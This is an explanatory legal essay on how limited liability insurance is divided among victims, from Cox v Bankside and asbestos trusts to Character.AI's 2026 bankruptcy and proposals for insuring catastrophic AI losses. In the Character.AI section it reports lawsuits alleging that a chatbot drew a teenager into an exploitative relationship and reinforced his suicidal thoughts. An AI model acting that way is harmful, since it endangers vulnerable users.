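A direct claim gives every victim a right against the insurer, but the insurer never owes more than the policy limit. Suppose three people establish claims of £8m, £6m and £6m, in that order, against an insolvent firm with a £10m policy and no other assets.

| Victim | Proven loss | First come, first served | Pro rata |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £8m | £8m | £4m |
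| B | £6m | £2m | £3m |
| C | £6m | nothing | £3m |

Under a first come, first served rule, the insurer pays claims in full, in the order victims establish them, until the money runs out. Under a pro rata rule, every victim receives the same fraction of their proven loss, here 50p in the pound.

The insurer pays £10m either way, but the first rule starts a race to judgment. If C had finished first and A last, C would have received £6m, B £4m and A nothing. The order alone can therefore change what A receives by up to £8m, so A has good reason to spend heavily on getting judgment quickly, although every pound A gains this way comes from B or C.

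If the order of payment were random, the three victims would receive £4m, £3m and £3m on average, the same as under the pro rata rule. First come, first served would then add risk and legal expense without raising anyone's average payment. Anyone defending it has to argue that the order reflects something better than luck, or that sharing the money costs too much.

### *Cox v Bankside*

The English rule comes from litigation over the losses at Lloyd's of London in the early 1990s. The members of Lloyd's, known as Names, underwrote insurance with their own money. Many sued the agents who had managed their underwriting, claiming the agents had negligently exposed them to unacceptable risks. The agents had liability insurance, but its limits were far too low for all the claims, and some agents were heading for insolvency. The Commercial Court chose certain cases to be heard first. According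 to the 1998 consultation paper by the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, the insurers asked the court whom they should pay.

In *Cox v Bankside* (1995), the Court of Appeal held that the insurers should pay the Names in the order they established their claims. It found no trust over the insurance money, no implied agreement to share it and nothing in the 1930 Act that required sharing. Names whose claims would be established later complained that the court's timetable had put them behind the others, and asked the judges to backdate later judgments to the date of the first. Sir Thomas Bingham called this their most promising argument, but the court rejected it. Lord Justice Saville reasoned that a court cannot hear every case at once, so some claimants would have come first under any timetable.

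The court recognised one exception. If a judge gives several judgments at the same time, the successful claimants share the money pro rata. Lord Justice Peter Gibson thought that a court could deliberately time its judgments this way in an appropriate case.

The rule can leave a late claimant worse off than they would have been before the 1930 Act. Suppose the firm in the example also owes £20m to lenders and suppliers. Under the old law, the £10m of insurance money would have been shared among creditors owed £40m in all, and C would have received £1.5m. If victims claim directly and are paid first come, first served, C gets nothing.

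### Why the Commissions kept the rule

In 2001 the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission considered replacing the rule with a statutory scheme. The people they consulted were evenly divided, and the Commissions decided against it. Running a scheme would mean identifying every claimant, including those whose injuries had not yet appeared, and paying an administrator out of the insurance money. People with simple claims would wait longer and receive less than their full loss.

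The Commissions also saw merit in first come, first served. It is quick and cheap, favours strong claims over speculative ones, and rewards people who take the risk of suing over those who wait to benefit from someone else's case. They admitted that it can penalise people who cannot afford to sue or who are trying to settle, and that it involves luck. But they thought policies were rarely too small for all the claims. *Cox* was the only reported case of this under the 1930 Act, and only one person they consulted had met the problem outside the Lloyd's litigation. Many policies limit what the insurer pays on each claim but not the total, so the money does not run out.

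These reasons make sense for a handful of business claims but are much weaker for a disaster. Suppose a chemical leak burns 200 people in one day and exposes 10,000 others to a substance that may give them cancer 10 to 30 years later. The cancer victims cannot claim early, however diligent they are, because they have no injury to sue over until they fall ill. Even among people who suffer losses on the day, the order of payment will depend largely on how easy each loss is to prove. A shopkeeper can produce invoices for ruined stock within weeks, whereas doctors may need years to predict what care a badly burned child will need.

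The Commissions also compared the victims with people who have claims against an uninsured firm. Those who claim early are paid in full, and those who claim after the firm has collapsed get a small share, so the Commissions saw no reason to treat insured claims differently. But the 2010 Act normally applies only after the firm has entered insolvency or been dissolved. By then an insolvent firm's ordinary creditors are sharing its assets in proportion to what they are owed, so the comparison supports sharing the insurance money in the same way.

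The remaining problems are complexity, delay and cost. Several schemes have tried to share limited funds among many victims, and their records show how serious these problems are.

### Part-payments after the *Hebei Spirit*

In December 2007 a crane barge struck the tanker *Hebei Spirit* off South Korea, and about 10,900 tonnes of crude oil escaped. The Civil Liability Convention and the international fund that supplements it made 321.6bn won (about £216m) available. Claimants asked for 4,227bn won, according to IOPC Funds (2020), the international oil pollution compensation bodies.

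The fund must treat claimants equally, so it could not pay the first ones in full. In June 2008 it decided to pay 35 per cent of each established loss and hold back the rest until it knew the total. It raised the share to 50 per cent only in October 2015. By the following spring, the courts and parties had resolved 119,111 of the 127,483 claims. IOPC Funds (2016) calculated that the money would cover 43 per cent of losses if the remaining claimants won everything they claimed, and 72 per cent if they won only what the first court had awarded them. The fund's director thought the lower awards more likely, subtracted 12 percentage points as a safety margin and recommended paying 60 per cent.

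In the end, the courts awarded 432.9bn won on 59,597 claims and rejected the other 67,886. The available money covered 74 per cent of the awards. If the fund had divided it in proportion to the original claims, it would have paid less than 8 per cent of each claim, and much of the money would have gone to people who turned out to be owed nothing.

The last distribution came in September 2019, almost 12 years after the spill. This seems to confirm the Commissions' fears about delay, but the victims did not have to wait for the final figures, because a special Korean law let the government pay them 100 per cent of their assessed losses and take over their claims against the insurer and the fund. The state bore the delay and the shortfall. Without that law, a fisherman with a proven loss would have had to manage on 35 per cent of it for more than seven years.

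A government may not always step in, and the fraction of losses paid can be much smaller. After the *Prestige* spill, the fund gave the Spanish court a list of payments set at 15.22 per cent of claimants' losses, according to Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds* (2023).

### Paying the limit into court

American insurers can stop a race among claimants through a procedure called interpleader. The insurer pays the policy limit into court and names everyone who may have a claim on it, and the court decides how to divide the money.

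*State Farm v Tashire* (1967) arose from a collision in California between a pickup truck and a Greyhound bus, which killed two people and injured more than 30. The truck driver's policy paid at most $20,000 for the whole accident, and a few of the passengers were already claiming over $1m. State Farm paid the $20,000 into a federal court in Oregon. The US Supreme Court held that the insurer could do this before anyone had won a judgment, because otherwise the first person to win or settle might take all or most of the money. But the Court refused to make the victims bring their claims against the bus company in the same court, because State Farm's small policy did not justify controlling the entire litigation.

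Interpleader needs no permanent administrator and works well after a crash, when everyone who was hurt is known. But the insurer chooses whether to use it, and may prefer to settle with some victims first. In *Texas Farmers v Soriano* (1994), the Texas Supreme Court allowed an insurer to make a reasonable settlement with one victim even though this left less for the others. A court also cannot sensibly divide the whole fund among the people before it if thousands more will fall ill later.

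### Asbestos trusts

Asbestos diseases can take decades to appear, so American courts have had to reserve money for people who do not yet know they are ill. The model for this was the trust that took over the liabilities of Johns-Manville, a large asbestos producer that filed for bankruptcy in 1982. The trust opened in 1988 and at first paid claims in full. Its planners expected 83,000 to 100,000 claims in total, at an average of $25,000 each. In its first year it settled 14,000 claims at an average of over $40,000. By March 1990 it had received more than 140,000 claims.

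Claimants could sue if the trust did not process their claims within 120 days, and other asbestos companies could bring the trust into their own cases. By spring 1990 the trust was a party to more than 90,000 lawsuits. The US District Court's *In Re Joint E. & S. Dist. Asbestos Litigation* (1995) recounts that judges suspended nearly all payments that summer, and that an official they appointed found the trust "deeply insolvent". The 1995 decision approved a settlement under which the trust would initially pay everyone 10 per cent of the value of their claim. The trust's projections, which the judges found reasonable overall, compared this with going back to full payment.

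| Projection to 2049 | Pro rata settlement | Full payment in order of trial |
|---|---|---|
| Claims paid | 503,921 | 71,641 |
| Claims never paid | none | 432,280 |
| Running costs per claim, 1995–2000, excluding litigation | $164 | $2,321 |
| Litigation and dispute resolution costs, 1995–2000 | $7m | $212m |

The forecast costs undermine the Commissions' view that sharing costs more, at least for mass claims. But pro rata payment accounts for only part of the saving, because the settlement also replaced most lawsuits with fixed values for each disease. A scheme that still held a full trial for every claimant would have saved much less.

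Congress wrote the Manville approach into section 524(g) of the Bankruptcy Code in 1994. A bankrupt company can transfer its asbestos liabilities and some of its assets, often including its insurance rights, to a trust. The court then bars claimants from suing the company and appoints a representative for future victims. The trust must be able to treat present and future claims in substantially the same way. By 2011 companies had set up 60 asbestos trusts with about $37bn in total, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

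A trust sets its payment percentage by dividing the money it expects to have by the value of all the claims it expects to receive. In the £10m example, suppose a trustee expects another £30m of claims later. The trustee divides £10m by the £50m total and pays 20p in the pound, so A receives £1.6m, B and C receive £1.2m each, and £6m stays in reserve. If only £10m of later claims arrive, the trustee can raise everyone to 33p. But if £90m arrive, the reserve will cover less than 7p in the pound for later claimants. The trustee will probably be unable to recover anything from A, B and C, so trustees have reason to set a low percentage at first.

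The Manville trust started with too high a percentage. The 1995 projections were based on the trust later raising it to 13.6 per cent. Instead claims surged again, and in 2001 the trust cut it to 5 per cent. In *Recent Developments in Assessing Future Asbestos Claims Under the FAIR Act*, Lederer (2005), the trust's chief financial officer, told the US Senate that it had received over 690,000 claims by September 2005. Lederer said that its forecasts had been much better for cancers than for milder conditions, where changes in law and in lawyers' behaviour affected the number of claims. At 5 per cent, someone with mesothelioma whose claim the trust valued at $350,000 would have received $17,500.

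Other trusts also pay a small fraction of each claim and revise that fraction. The trust for Celotex, another asbestos company, must reconsider its percentage at least every two years under its *Fifth Amended and Restated* trust agreement (Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust, 2021). In June 2023 it cut the figure from 8 to 7 per cent (Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust, 2023). Claimants whose cases the trust reviews individually get whatever percentage applies on the day it pays them, so timing still slightly affects how much they receive.

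The Commissions' critics tend to overlook a drawback of reserving money for future victims. Someone dying now receives a few pence in the pound so that people who may never claim can receive the same. Reserving is still the fairer rule where later victims are certain to exist and experts can roughly estimate their number. If all the injuries appear within a year or two, a deadline for claims and part-payments that rise over time share the money fairly without such a large reserve.

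### Defence costs

All these rules divide what is left of the limit, which defence costs may already have reduced. Under many policies for professionals and company directors, as under the standard American nuclear policy, the cost of defending claims counts towards the limit. If the insurer in the example spends £3m on the defence, only £7m remains. Under first come, first served, A takes all of it. Under pro rata division, the three victims receive £2.8m, £2.1m and £2.1m.

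A race among victims to be paid first raises defence costs, because the insurer has to fight many cases at once. The Manville trust, though not an insurer, spent over $40m on outside defence lawyers in part of 1990.

Courts have disagreed on whether victims can stop insurers from spending the policy limit on defence costs. The old New South Wales charge over insurance money, and a similar one in New Zealand, arose on the date of the event that injured the victim. In *Chubb v Moore* (2013), the New South Wales Court of Appeal let insurers keep paying directors' defence costs from the same limit. Later that year, in *BFSL v Steigrad*, New Zealand's Supreme Court held that the charge took priority over those costs. The directors in that case had NZ$20m of cover and faced a claim of more than NZ$450m. The uncertainty particularly concerned the NSW Law Reform Commission when it reviewed the charge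 in 2016.

The directors had a reasonable argument, since they had bought the policy partly to pay for a defence and the claims against them might have been unfounded. Victims can answer that a defence which uses up the policy leaves no cover for anyone once the victims have proved their case. Separate limits for defence costs and damages would meet both concerns, but the premium would be higher.

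### One event or many?

The size of the limit may be in dispute. A policy might cover up to £10m for each event, with no overall cap. If two explosions at a plant each cause £10m of injuries, the insurer owes £20m if they count as two events but only £10m if they count as one. Insurance lawyers call treating several losses as one event "aggregation".

Aggregation can also help claimants, because fewer excesses are then deducted. Companies in the Lloyds TSB group had compensated some 22,000 customers for badly sold pensions. Their policy had an excess of £1m per claim, and no customer's claim was above £35,000, so the insurers owed nothing unless the claims counted as one. The Court of Appeal combined them in 2001, but the House of Lords reversed the decision in 2003, because the policy allowed claims to be combined only if they resulted from a single act or omission or a related series of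 them. Mondaq's *One up for Lloyds* noted after the 2001 decision that aggregation could instead reduce what insurers pay where a limit applies to each claim.

The policy's exact wording therefore matters. In *The Financial Conduct Authority and Others v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (2021), a case about businesses' losses during the Covid-19 epidemic, the UK Supreme Court held that separate infections are one "occurrence" only if time, place and cause link them closely enough. A disease spreading across a country is not one occurrence. But some policies use a broader test and combine all losses from one "originating cause". Suppose a mistake at a factory contaminates a medicine that injures people in 50 towns over two years. Those injuries are probably many occurrences, but they may well have a single originating cause. If so, one £10m limit has to cover all of them.

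A law that requires firms to carry £10m of cover therefore gives victims little assurance unless it also specifies what the £10m must pay for. The American minimums for hazardous waste sites, for example, apply per accident and per year, and exclude legal defence costs.

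## Character.AI's bankruptcy and the insurance AI companies carry

Character.AI is a chatbot service where people talk with AI companions, most of them created by other users. Families sued the company behind it, Character Technologies, over suicides and other injuries among children who used the service. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its case is an early test of what happens to injury claims when an AI company runs out of money.

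### The lawsuits and the bankruptcy

Two former Google employees, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in November 2021. By March 2023 it was valued at more than $1bn, although it had no revenue, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026). In 2024 the founders and dozens of colleagues left for Google as part of a $2.7bn deal.

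Weeks later Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, as Jones (2026) recounts in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. By October 2025 families had filed six such suits against Character.AI and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025).

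In January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle suits over injuries to underage users, including two suicides (Law360, *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*). Social media companies were fighting similar claims in court (Miller, 2026, *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety*). On 8 January Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The Attorney General's suit, *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc*, also names the company's two founders as defendants. Garcia's case formally ended in October, after the settlement.

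Because the families settled, no jury decided whether the company was liable for a user's suicide. Anyone who brings a later claim will still have to prove liability, and may have to overcome the argument that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output.

Character.AI filed under Chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Lawsuits were probably not the main cause. In 2025 the company spent $10m a month on computing, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3m a month, and in August 2026 it was still losing $8m to $9m a month. It had more than $50m of debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

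Character.AI held an auction in December. A company called Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of more than $32m in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7m. Disney offered another $20m for a permanent licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

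The two bids would bring in $44.7m in cash, which is less than the company's debts. Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid before ordinary creditors. If the company kept losing money at August's rate, it would lose another $21m to $24m between the filing and 31 December, when it expects to complete the sales. An injured user with no claim on insurance would therefore probably recover only part of any award.

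### The automatic stay

Suppose a teenager in Texas spent a week in hospital in August 2026, and her parents blame her conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. They had not sued by 12 October, when the company filed for bankruptcy. The filing triggered an automatic stay, which needs no judge's order. The stay prevents the family from suing the company over anything that happened before that date, and it would have halted a suit already under way. If the time limit for suing expires during the stay, the family will have at least 30 days to sue after learning that the stay has ended.

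The stay prevents a race among creditors to seize the company's assets, which helps victims who are slow to sue. It generally protects only the bankrupt company, so the family could still sue Google or the founders if it had a case against them. This matters when the other defendant is as rich as Google. But courts sometimes extend the stay to other defendants. In *A.H. Robins v Piccinin* (1986), a federal appeals court halted suits against people who shared the insurance of A.H. Robins, the bankrupt maker of the Dalkon Shield contraceptive, or could claim an indemnity from the company.

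State regulators are in a better position than the family because the stay does not stop a government from enforcing laws that protect public health, safety or consumers. So Kentucky can probably continue its suit and win a money judgment, but it cannot collect the money outside the bankruptcy.

### Who owns the policy and the insurance money

When a firm files for bankruptcy, its property passes into an "estate", which the court supervises for the benefit of creditors. Most American courts treat a liability policy as part of the estate, because the firm has rights under it. An insurer and a victim therefore cannot agree on their own to cancel the policy.

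Whether the money a policy pays out belongs to the bankruptcy estate is a separate question. In *Houston v Edgeworth* (1993), the Fifth Circuit let a patient's family sue her doctor to collect from his malpractice insurer, even though they had filed no claim in his bankruptcy. It reasoned that the insurance money was not part of the estate because the doctor could never have kept it for himself. On this view, Chaplin, the pedestrian whose damages went to a motor company's creditors in 1927, would have collected the £500 himself.

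Courts may take a different view when the policy is too small for all the victims. In 2016 a bus operated by OGA Charters, which had $5m of cover, overturned in Texas, killing nine people and injuring more than 40. Some of the victims reached a settlement with the insurer that would have used up the whole policy, so the others forced the operator into bankruptcy. In *OGA Charters* (2018), the Fifth Circuit held that the insurance money belonged to the bankruptcy estate, because the claims far exceeded the policy limit and threatened the operator's other assets.

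The decision let a bankruptcy court control how the victims shared the money, instead of letting it go to whoever settled first. For victims of a large AI accident, this could be an important advantage of bankruptcy over separate lawsuits, although bankruptcy, like other ways of sharing a limited fund, delays payment.

Insurance can also protect money that victims have already received. A bankrupt firm's estate can often recover payments the firm made to creditors in the 90 days before it filed, so that those creditors share the loss with the others. If the firm pays an injury settlement from its own funds during those 90 days, the victim may have to return it. A payment by the insurer is normally safe, because the money never belonged to the firm.

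### Permission to sue for the insurance

The Texas family can ask the bankruptcy court to lift the stay so it can sue the company. Judges are more willing to agree if the family promises to collect only from insurance and the insurer is paying for the defence, since the suit then costs the estate little. Bankruptcy judges in Delaware usually apply a test from *Rexene Products* (1992). They weigh the harm the suit would do to the estate against the hardship of making the victim wait, and ask whether the victim has some chance of winning.

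Federal law gives injury and wrongful death trials to the district courts rather than the bankruptcy judge, unless the parties go back to a state court. The family would sue the company, prove that it was liable and then claim on the policy. This resembles the procedure British victims had to follow before 2016, except that the family would not have to revive a dissolved company.

The policy may also have a self-insured retention, an amount the firm must pay before the insurer pays anything. Suppose the family wins $3m and the retention is $1m. The insurer should owe $2m. But if the policy makes payment of the first $1m a condition of cover, the insurer may argue that it owes nothing, because the bankrupt company never paid. The shipowners' club in *The Fanti* won with a similar argument. Proskauer, a law firm, notes that some policies have no significant retention, that insurers have sometimes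 waived it, and that some plaintiffs have agreed to pay it themselves, though the Texas family would be unlikely to have $1m to do so.

### When the company emerges, or disappears

A firm that reorganises under Chapter 11 normally receives a discharge, which releases it from its old debts. Under section 524(e) of the Bankruptcy Code, this does not release anyone else who is liable for the same debt. Courts have therefore let victims sue a discharged firm in name only, to establish that it was liable and then collect from its insurer, with the firm itself paying nothing.

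Character Technologies may never receive a discharge, because a company that sells substantially all its assets and stops doing business does not get one under the Bankruptcy Code. Victims could then have a valid claim against a company with no assets left. Section 524(e) would matter less to them than whether the company still existed and whether anyone would defend it or cooperate with the insurer.

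Delaware generally allows suits against a dissolved corporation for three years. Claimants who came later used to risk losing their claims, as Mrs Bradley did in England. In *Krafft-Murphy* (2013), which concerned asbestos claims against a dissolved contractor, the Delaware Supreme Court held that unused liability insurance was property of the corporation. A court could therefore appoint a receiver to act for the corporation even after the three years had passed. This helps people whose injuries appear late, but they must pay lawyers to obtain a receiver before they can pursue the injury claim.

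### What a sale "free and clear" removes

The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Buyers pay more for a business if they do not inherit its lawsuits, and the extra money goes to the creditors. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, held in *Trans World Airlines* (2003) that American Airlines had bought TWA's assets free of discrimination claims against TWA.

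The contract Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November required a court order finding that the buyer had no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale closed, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. If the court grants the order, the Texas family probably won't be able to sue the new owner over conversations in 2026, even though the new owner is running the same app with the same models.

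The protection may have limits. A user who talked to a chatbot both before and after the sale could claim for the later conversations, though a court might struggle to decide which conversations caused the injury. People who received no proper notice of the sale may also not be bound by it. In *Elliott v General Motors* (2016), a federal appeals court refused to let the new General Motors use a 2009 sale order to block claims by owners of cars with a faulty ignition switch, because the old company should have known about the fault and had not told them that the sale would affect their claims.

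The estate can also sell the liability policies, usually back to the insurers that wrote them. The Boy Scouts of America filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in 2020, facing tens of thousands of sexual abuse claims. Its insurers paid more than $1.6bn towards a fund for victims and in return bought back their policies free of further claims. In 2025 the Third Circuit refused to undo those sales. If an insurer buys back its policy, a victim's right to sue the insurer may be worth nothing, because no policy remains.

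A sale of this kind resembles the cheap settlement in *Normid*, except that a court must approve it and victims can object. These safeguards mainly protect victims who already know they have a claim. In *Harrington v Purdue Pharma* (2024), the US Supreme Court restricted a related practice by holding that a Chapter 11 plan generally cannot release parties other than the debtor from liability without the victims' consent, though asbestos cases have their own statute.

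The states' attorneys general have concentrated on users' data. Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) reports that 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer in October, and that the standard sale contract the company filed in November included none of them. Later, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale of the platform and its data, which include the chats of more than 21 million American accounts (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale*, 2026). The court ordered an independent privacy expert to review the sale.

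These chats are also evidence. The Texas parents would need their daughter's conversations to show what the chatbot told her. The company has promised not to transfer under-18s' accounts or data to the buyer, which protects their privacy but does not settle who will keep the records or for how long. The states want the most sensitive data left out of the sale, and have cited cases in which regulators made companies destroy models built on improperly collected data. If the estate deletes minors' chats before those minors have had a chance to file claims, it may destroy the best evidence of how they were harmed.

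### Deadlines for people who do not know they have a claim

In a Chapter 11 case, the court normally sets a "bar date", after which most creditors can no longer claim on the estate. The company must write to creditors it knows about, but a published notice is usually enough for unknown creditors. Character Technologies listed more than 200 parties to be notified, and it has 21 million American accounts. Most users have no claim, but parents who have not yet connected a child's illness with the service are unlikely to be on the list or to read legal notices.

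A late diagnosis does not necessarily give a victim a later deadline. In *Grossman's* (2010), a woman bought building products containing asbestos in 1977 from a retailer that went bankrupt 20 years later, and she was diagnosed with mesothelioma in 2007. The Third Circuit held that her claim arose when she was exposed to the asbestos, before the bankruptcy, although she did not yet have the disease. But a court also had to consider whether it was fair to hold her to a deadline that passed before she knew she was ill. If courts treat harmful conversations with a chatbot the same way, most injuries from before October 2026 will count as old claims, even if the symptoms appear later.

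Missing the bar date may not prevent a claim on insurance. The family in *Edgeworth* filed no claim in the bankruptcy but could still pursue the insurer. Even so, a lawyer would advise the Texas parents to file a bankruptcy claim, because the company's insurance may be too small or may not cover the injury.

### No direct action in Delaware, and no easy way to find the policy

Delaware has no general direct action statute, and its courts have long required injured people to establish the wrongdoer's liability before they can claim on its insurance. A bankruptcy in Delaware would not give a victim from another state a direct action, because that right depends on the law that governs the accident or the policy. Texas also requires a judgment or settlement first. California, where Character Technologies has its headquarters, requires liability policies issued there to let a victim with an unpaid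 injury judgment sue the insurer. The insured's bankruptcy does not release the insurer.

A victim in Louisiana might be able to sue the insurer directly under that state's exception for bankrupt defendants, and one in Wisconsin would not need an exception. Two children with the same injury and claims under the same policy could therefore have different rights because of where they live. Even in those states, an insurer might ask the Delaware court to halt the suit, arguing that it would use up a policy that belongs to the estate. *OGA Charters* suggests that the insurer would have a good argument if many victims were competing for a small limit.

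All of this assumes victims can find out about the insurance. The price of Disney's licence is public, but it is unclear which insurers covered Character Technologies for injuries, what their limits were or whether they excluded harm from chatbots. Neither the company's announcement of the auction result nor Bot Mutiny's report on the first filings mentions liability insurance. The early court documents Bot Mutiny reviewed did not address how the bankruptcy would treat lawsuits against the company.

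A bankrupt company must eventually list its interests in insurance policies among its assets, but it need not list the exclusions. In an ordinary federal lawsuit, each defendant must give the plaintiff any policy that might cover the judgment. The Texas family cannot get the policy that way while the stay prevents it from suing. It could ask the bankruptcy court for permission to demand documents from the company, but it would have to hire a lawyer in Delaware before knowing whether the claim is worth pursuing. Under the UK Act of 2010, a victim of a company in a British insolvency procedure can get the same information by writing to the company or its broker.

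### How much cover AI companies have

A little more is known about the largest developers' insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300m of cover for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the matter put the figure much lower. Even $300m is 1.5 per cent of the roughly $20bn that Trout took as the most cover one company could buy.

A developer's liability can quickly exceed such a sum. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 works, and it drew on its own funds to do so. The settlement is evidence of what a developer can afford, but not of how insurers would treat an injury claim, because a dispute over pirated books raises different questions of cover. If a company with $300m of usable insurance and no other money had owed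 $1.5bn, its victims would have received 20 cents in the dollar.

Smaller companies can buy specialist AI insurance, typically with limits of $25m to $50m. Many of these policies cover businesses that use AI against its mistakes, such as a customer service chatbot giving false information. A policy of this size could cover several serious injuries. But if an AI system injured 1,000 people and their losses averaged $3m each, a $50m policy would cover less than 2% of the total, and OpenAI's reported $300m would cover 10%.

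Large developers have so far been able to make up the difference by raising more money from investors, but Character Technologies could not. It was once valued at more than $1bn, but the two winning bids include less than $45m in cash, so the valuation was a poor measure of what would be left for victims. A company can also lose its ability to pay while lawsuits are under way, as Character Technologies did within two years of Garcia's complaint.

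### When the policy excludes AI

Victims gain nothing from a right to sue an insurer if the policy excludes their loss. Companies usually buy several kinds of liability insurance, and an injury caused by a chatbot may fall outside all of them.

| Policy | What it mainly covers | Why it might not pay an injured chatbot user |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Bodily injury and damage to property | It may exclude injuries connected with AI |
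| Technology errors and omissions | Customers' financial losses from faulty products or services | It usually excludes bodily injury |
| Cyber | Data breaches and attacks on computer systems | It usually excludes bodily injury |
| Directors' and officers' | Claims over how managers ran the company | It usually excludes bodily injury |
| Specialist AI | Losses from the AI failures that it lists | Bodily injury may not be on the list |

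General liability insurance therefore matters most to someone like the Texas teenager, and insurers have been narrowing it. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. One version removes cover for bodily injury and property damage as well as for wrongs such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for some of its policies other than general liability, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI.

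US state regulators have approved AI exclusions, but companies with unusual risks often buy from "surplus lines" insurers, which generally do not need a regulator's approval for their policy wording. An AI developer's policy may therefore contain an exclusion that no regulator has reviewed.

The exclusions also affect people injured by businesses that merely use AI. Suppose a clinic's chatbot tells a patient with chest pain to rest at home, and a nurse who should have checked the advice does not. If the clinic's general liability policy would otherwise cover the patient's injury but excludes any injury "arising out of" generative AI, the insurer may refuse to pay even though the nurse was also careless. A court would have to decide how closely an injury must be connected to AI for the exclusion to apply.

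Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because thousands of their policyholders may use the same model. An executive at Aon, an insurance broker, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of $400m or $500m at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. American insurers commonly exclude nuclear accidents too, but Congress arranged other cover for those, and there is no equivalent for AI.

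Victims have a weak case for overriding an AI exclusion in an existing policy, as with other exclusions, because the firm never paid for that cover. Legislators can require future policies to include it, as they did for motorists and tanker owners, but letting victims sue the insurer directly does not by itself add cover that the policy lacks.

Coverage for people already injured depends largely on which year's policy applies. An "occurrence" policy covers injuries that happen while it is in force, however late the victim claims, so a child injured in 2024 might be able to claim on a policy written before insurers adopted the standard AI exclusions. A "claims-made" policy covers only claims made while it is in force, so a claim in 2026 would fall under the newer wording. If the company has sold its business and let the policy lapse, a claim in 2027 may not be covered at all. Insurers often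 sell an extension for late claims, but a bankrupt company has little cash to pay for one.

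## Should victims of an AI catastrophe be able to sue the insurer or backstop?

An AI-assisted attack on a power grid, or the release of a pathogen that a model helped design, could cost hundreds of times what bidders offered for Character.AI's assets. Several authors have proposed insurance schemes for losses on that scale, mainly to make developers more careful or to keep insurers in the market. They pay less attention to how an injured person would collect if the developer became insolvent.

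### Proposals for insurance and backstops

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) borrows from American nuclear law to propose special rules for a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. Legislators might define it by the size of the losses, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat or the people and things affected. Only the model's developer would be liable, without proof of fault and up to a cap. The developer could still argue that a victim had wrongly caused the event or had failed to limit her losses. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200bn would make developers more careful, and expects that it would only reduce AI development.

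Developers would have to insure this liability, partly because they could not pay for a catastrophe themselves. Trout also thinks the most successful companies are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium makes them pay for the risk whatever they believe. He does not propose a direct claim against the insurer, but his scheme would make such a claim more valuable. If a hospital's AI system caused a catastrophe, patients could not sue the hospital, because only the developer would be liable. If the developer was bankrupt and had broken the terms of its insurance policy, they would have nobody left to sue.

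The compulsory insurance in Trout's 2025 paper would cover catastrophic risks at a few large developers. Trout would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own together. He would bar pure captives, insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself. The ban would protect victims, because a captive may have little money beyond what its failed parent put in. Legislators would have to decide separately who can claim on the policy, since that does not depend on who owns the insurer.

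*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler 2025) proposes three tiers of coverage: compulsory liability insurance for developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models), an industry pool for smaller recurring losses, and federally backed reinsurance for rare extreme losses. Victims could claim on the federal tier only if the statute creating it gave them that right.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes a similar proposal. Private insurers would pay first, the AI industry second and the federal government last. The paper cites an industry report that suggests about $500m of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. CSIS wants Congress to prepare the backstop now but to wait for better data on losses before setting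 its terms. The proposal does not give victims a direct claim.

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil propose raising the money from investors instead. A developer would set up a separate company that sells catastrophe bonds and holds the proceeds as collateral, and the developer would pay the investors interest. If a defined catastrophe happened, the collateral would fund payouts and the investors would lose it. Reti and Weil guess that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money a year and would want four to six times that on top, so the developer would pay 10 to 14 per cent a year. If five developers each paid $10m a year, their $50m would support between about $350m and $500m of collateral. They think the market could reach $3bn to $5bn within years.

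The collateral would survive the developer's bankruptcy, an advantage over the developer's own promise to pay. But the essay does not set out a right for victims to claim it. If the contract paid the developer, the developer's other creditors might share the money, as the motor company's creditors did in *Harrington*. The UK Act of 2010 might not help, because it transfers rights under liability insurance, and a bond that pays out when a measurable event occurs may not count as liability insurance.

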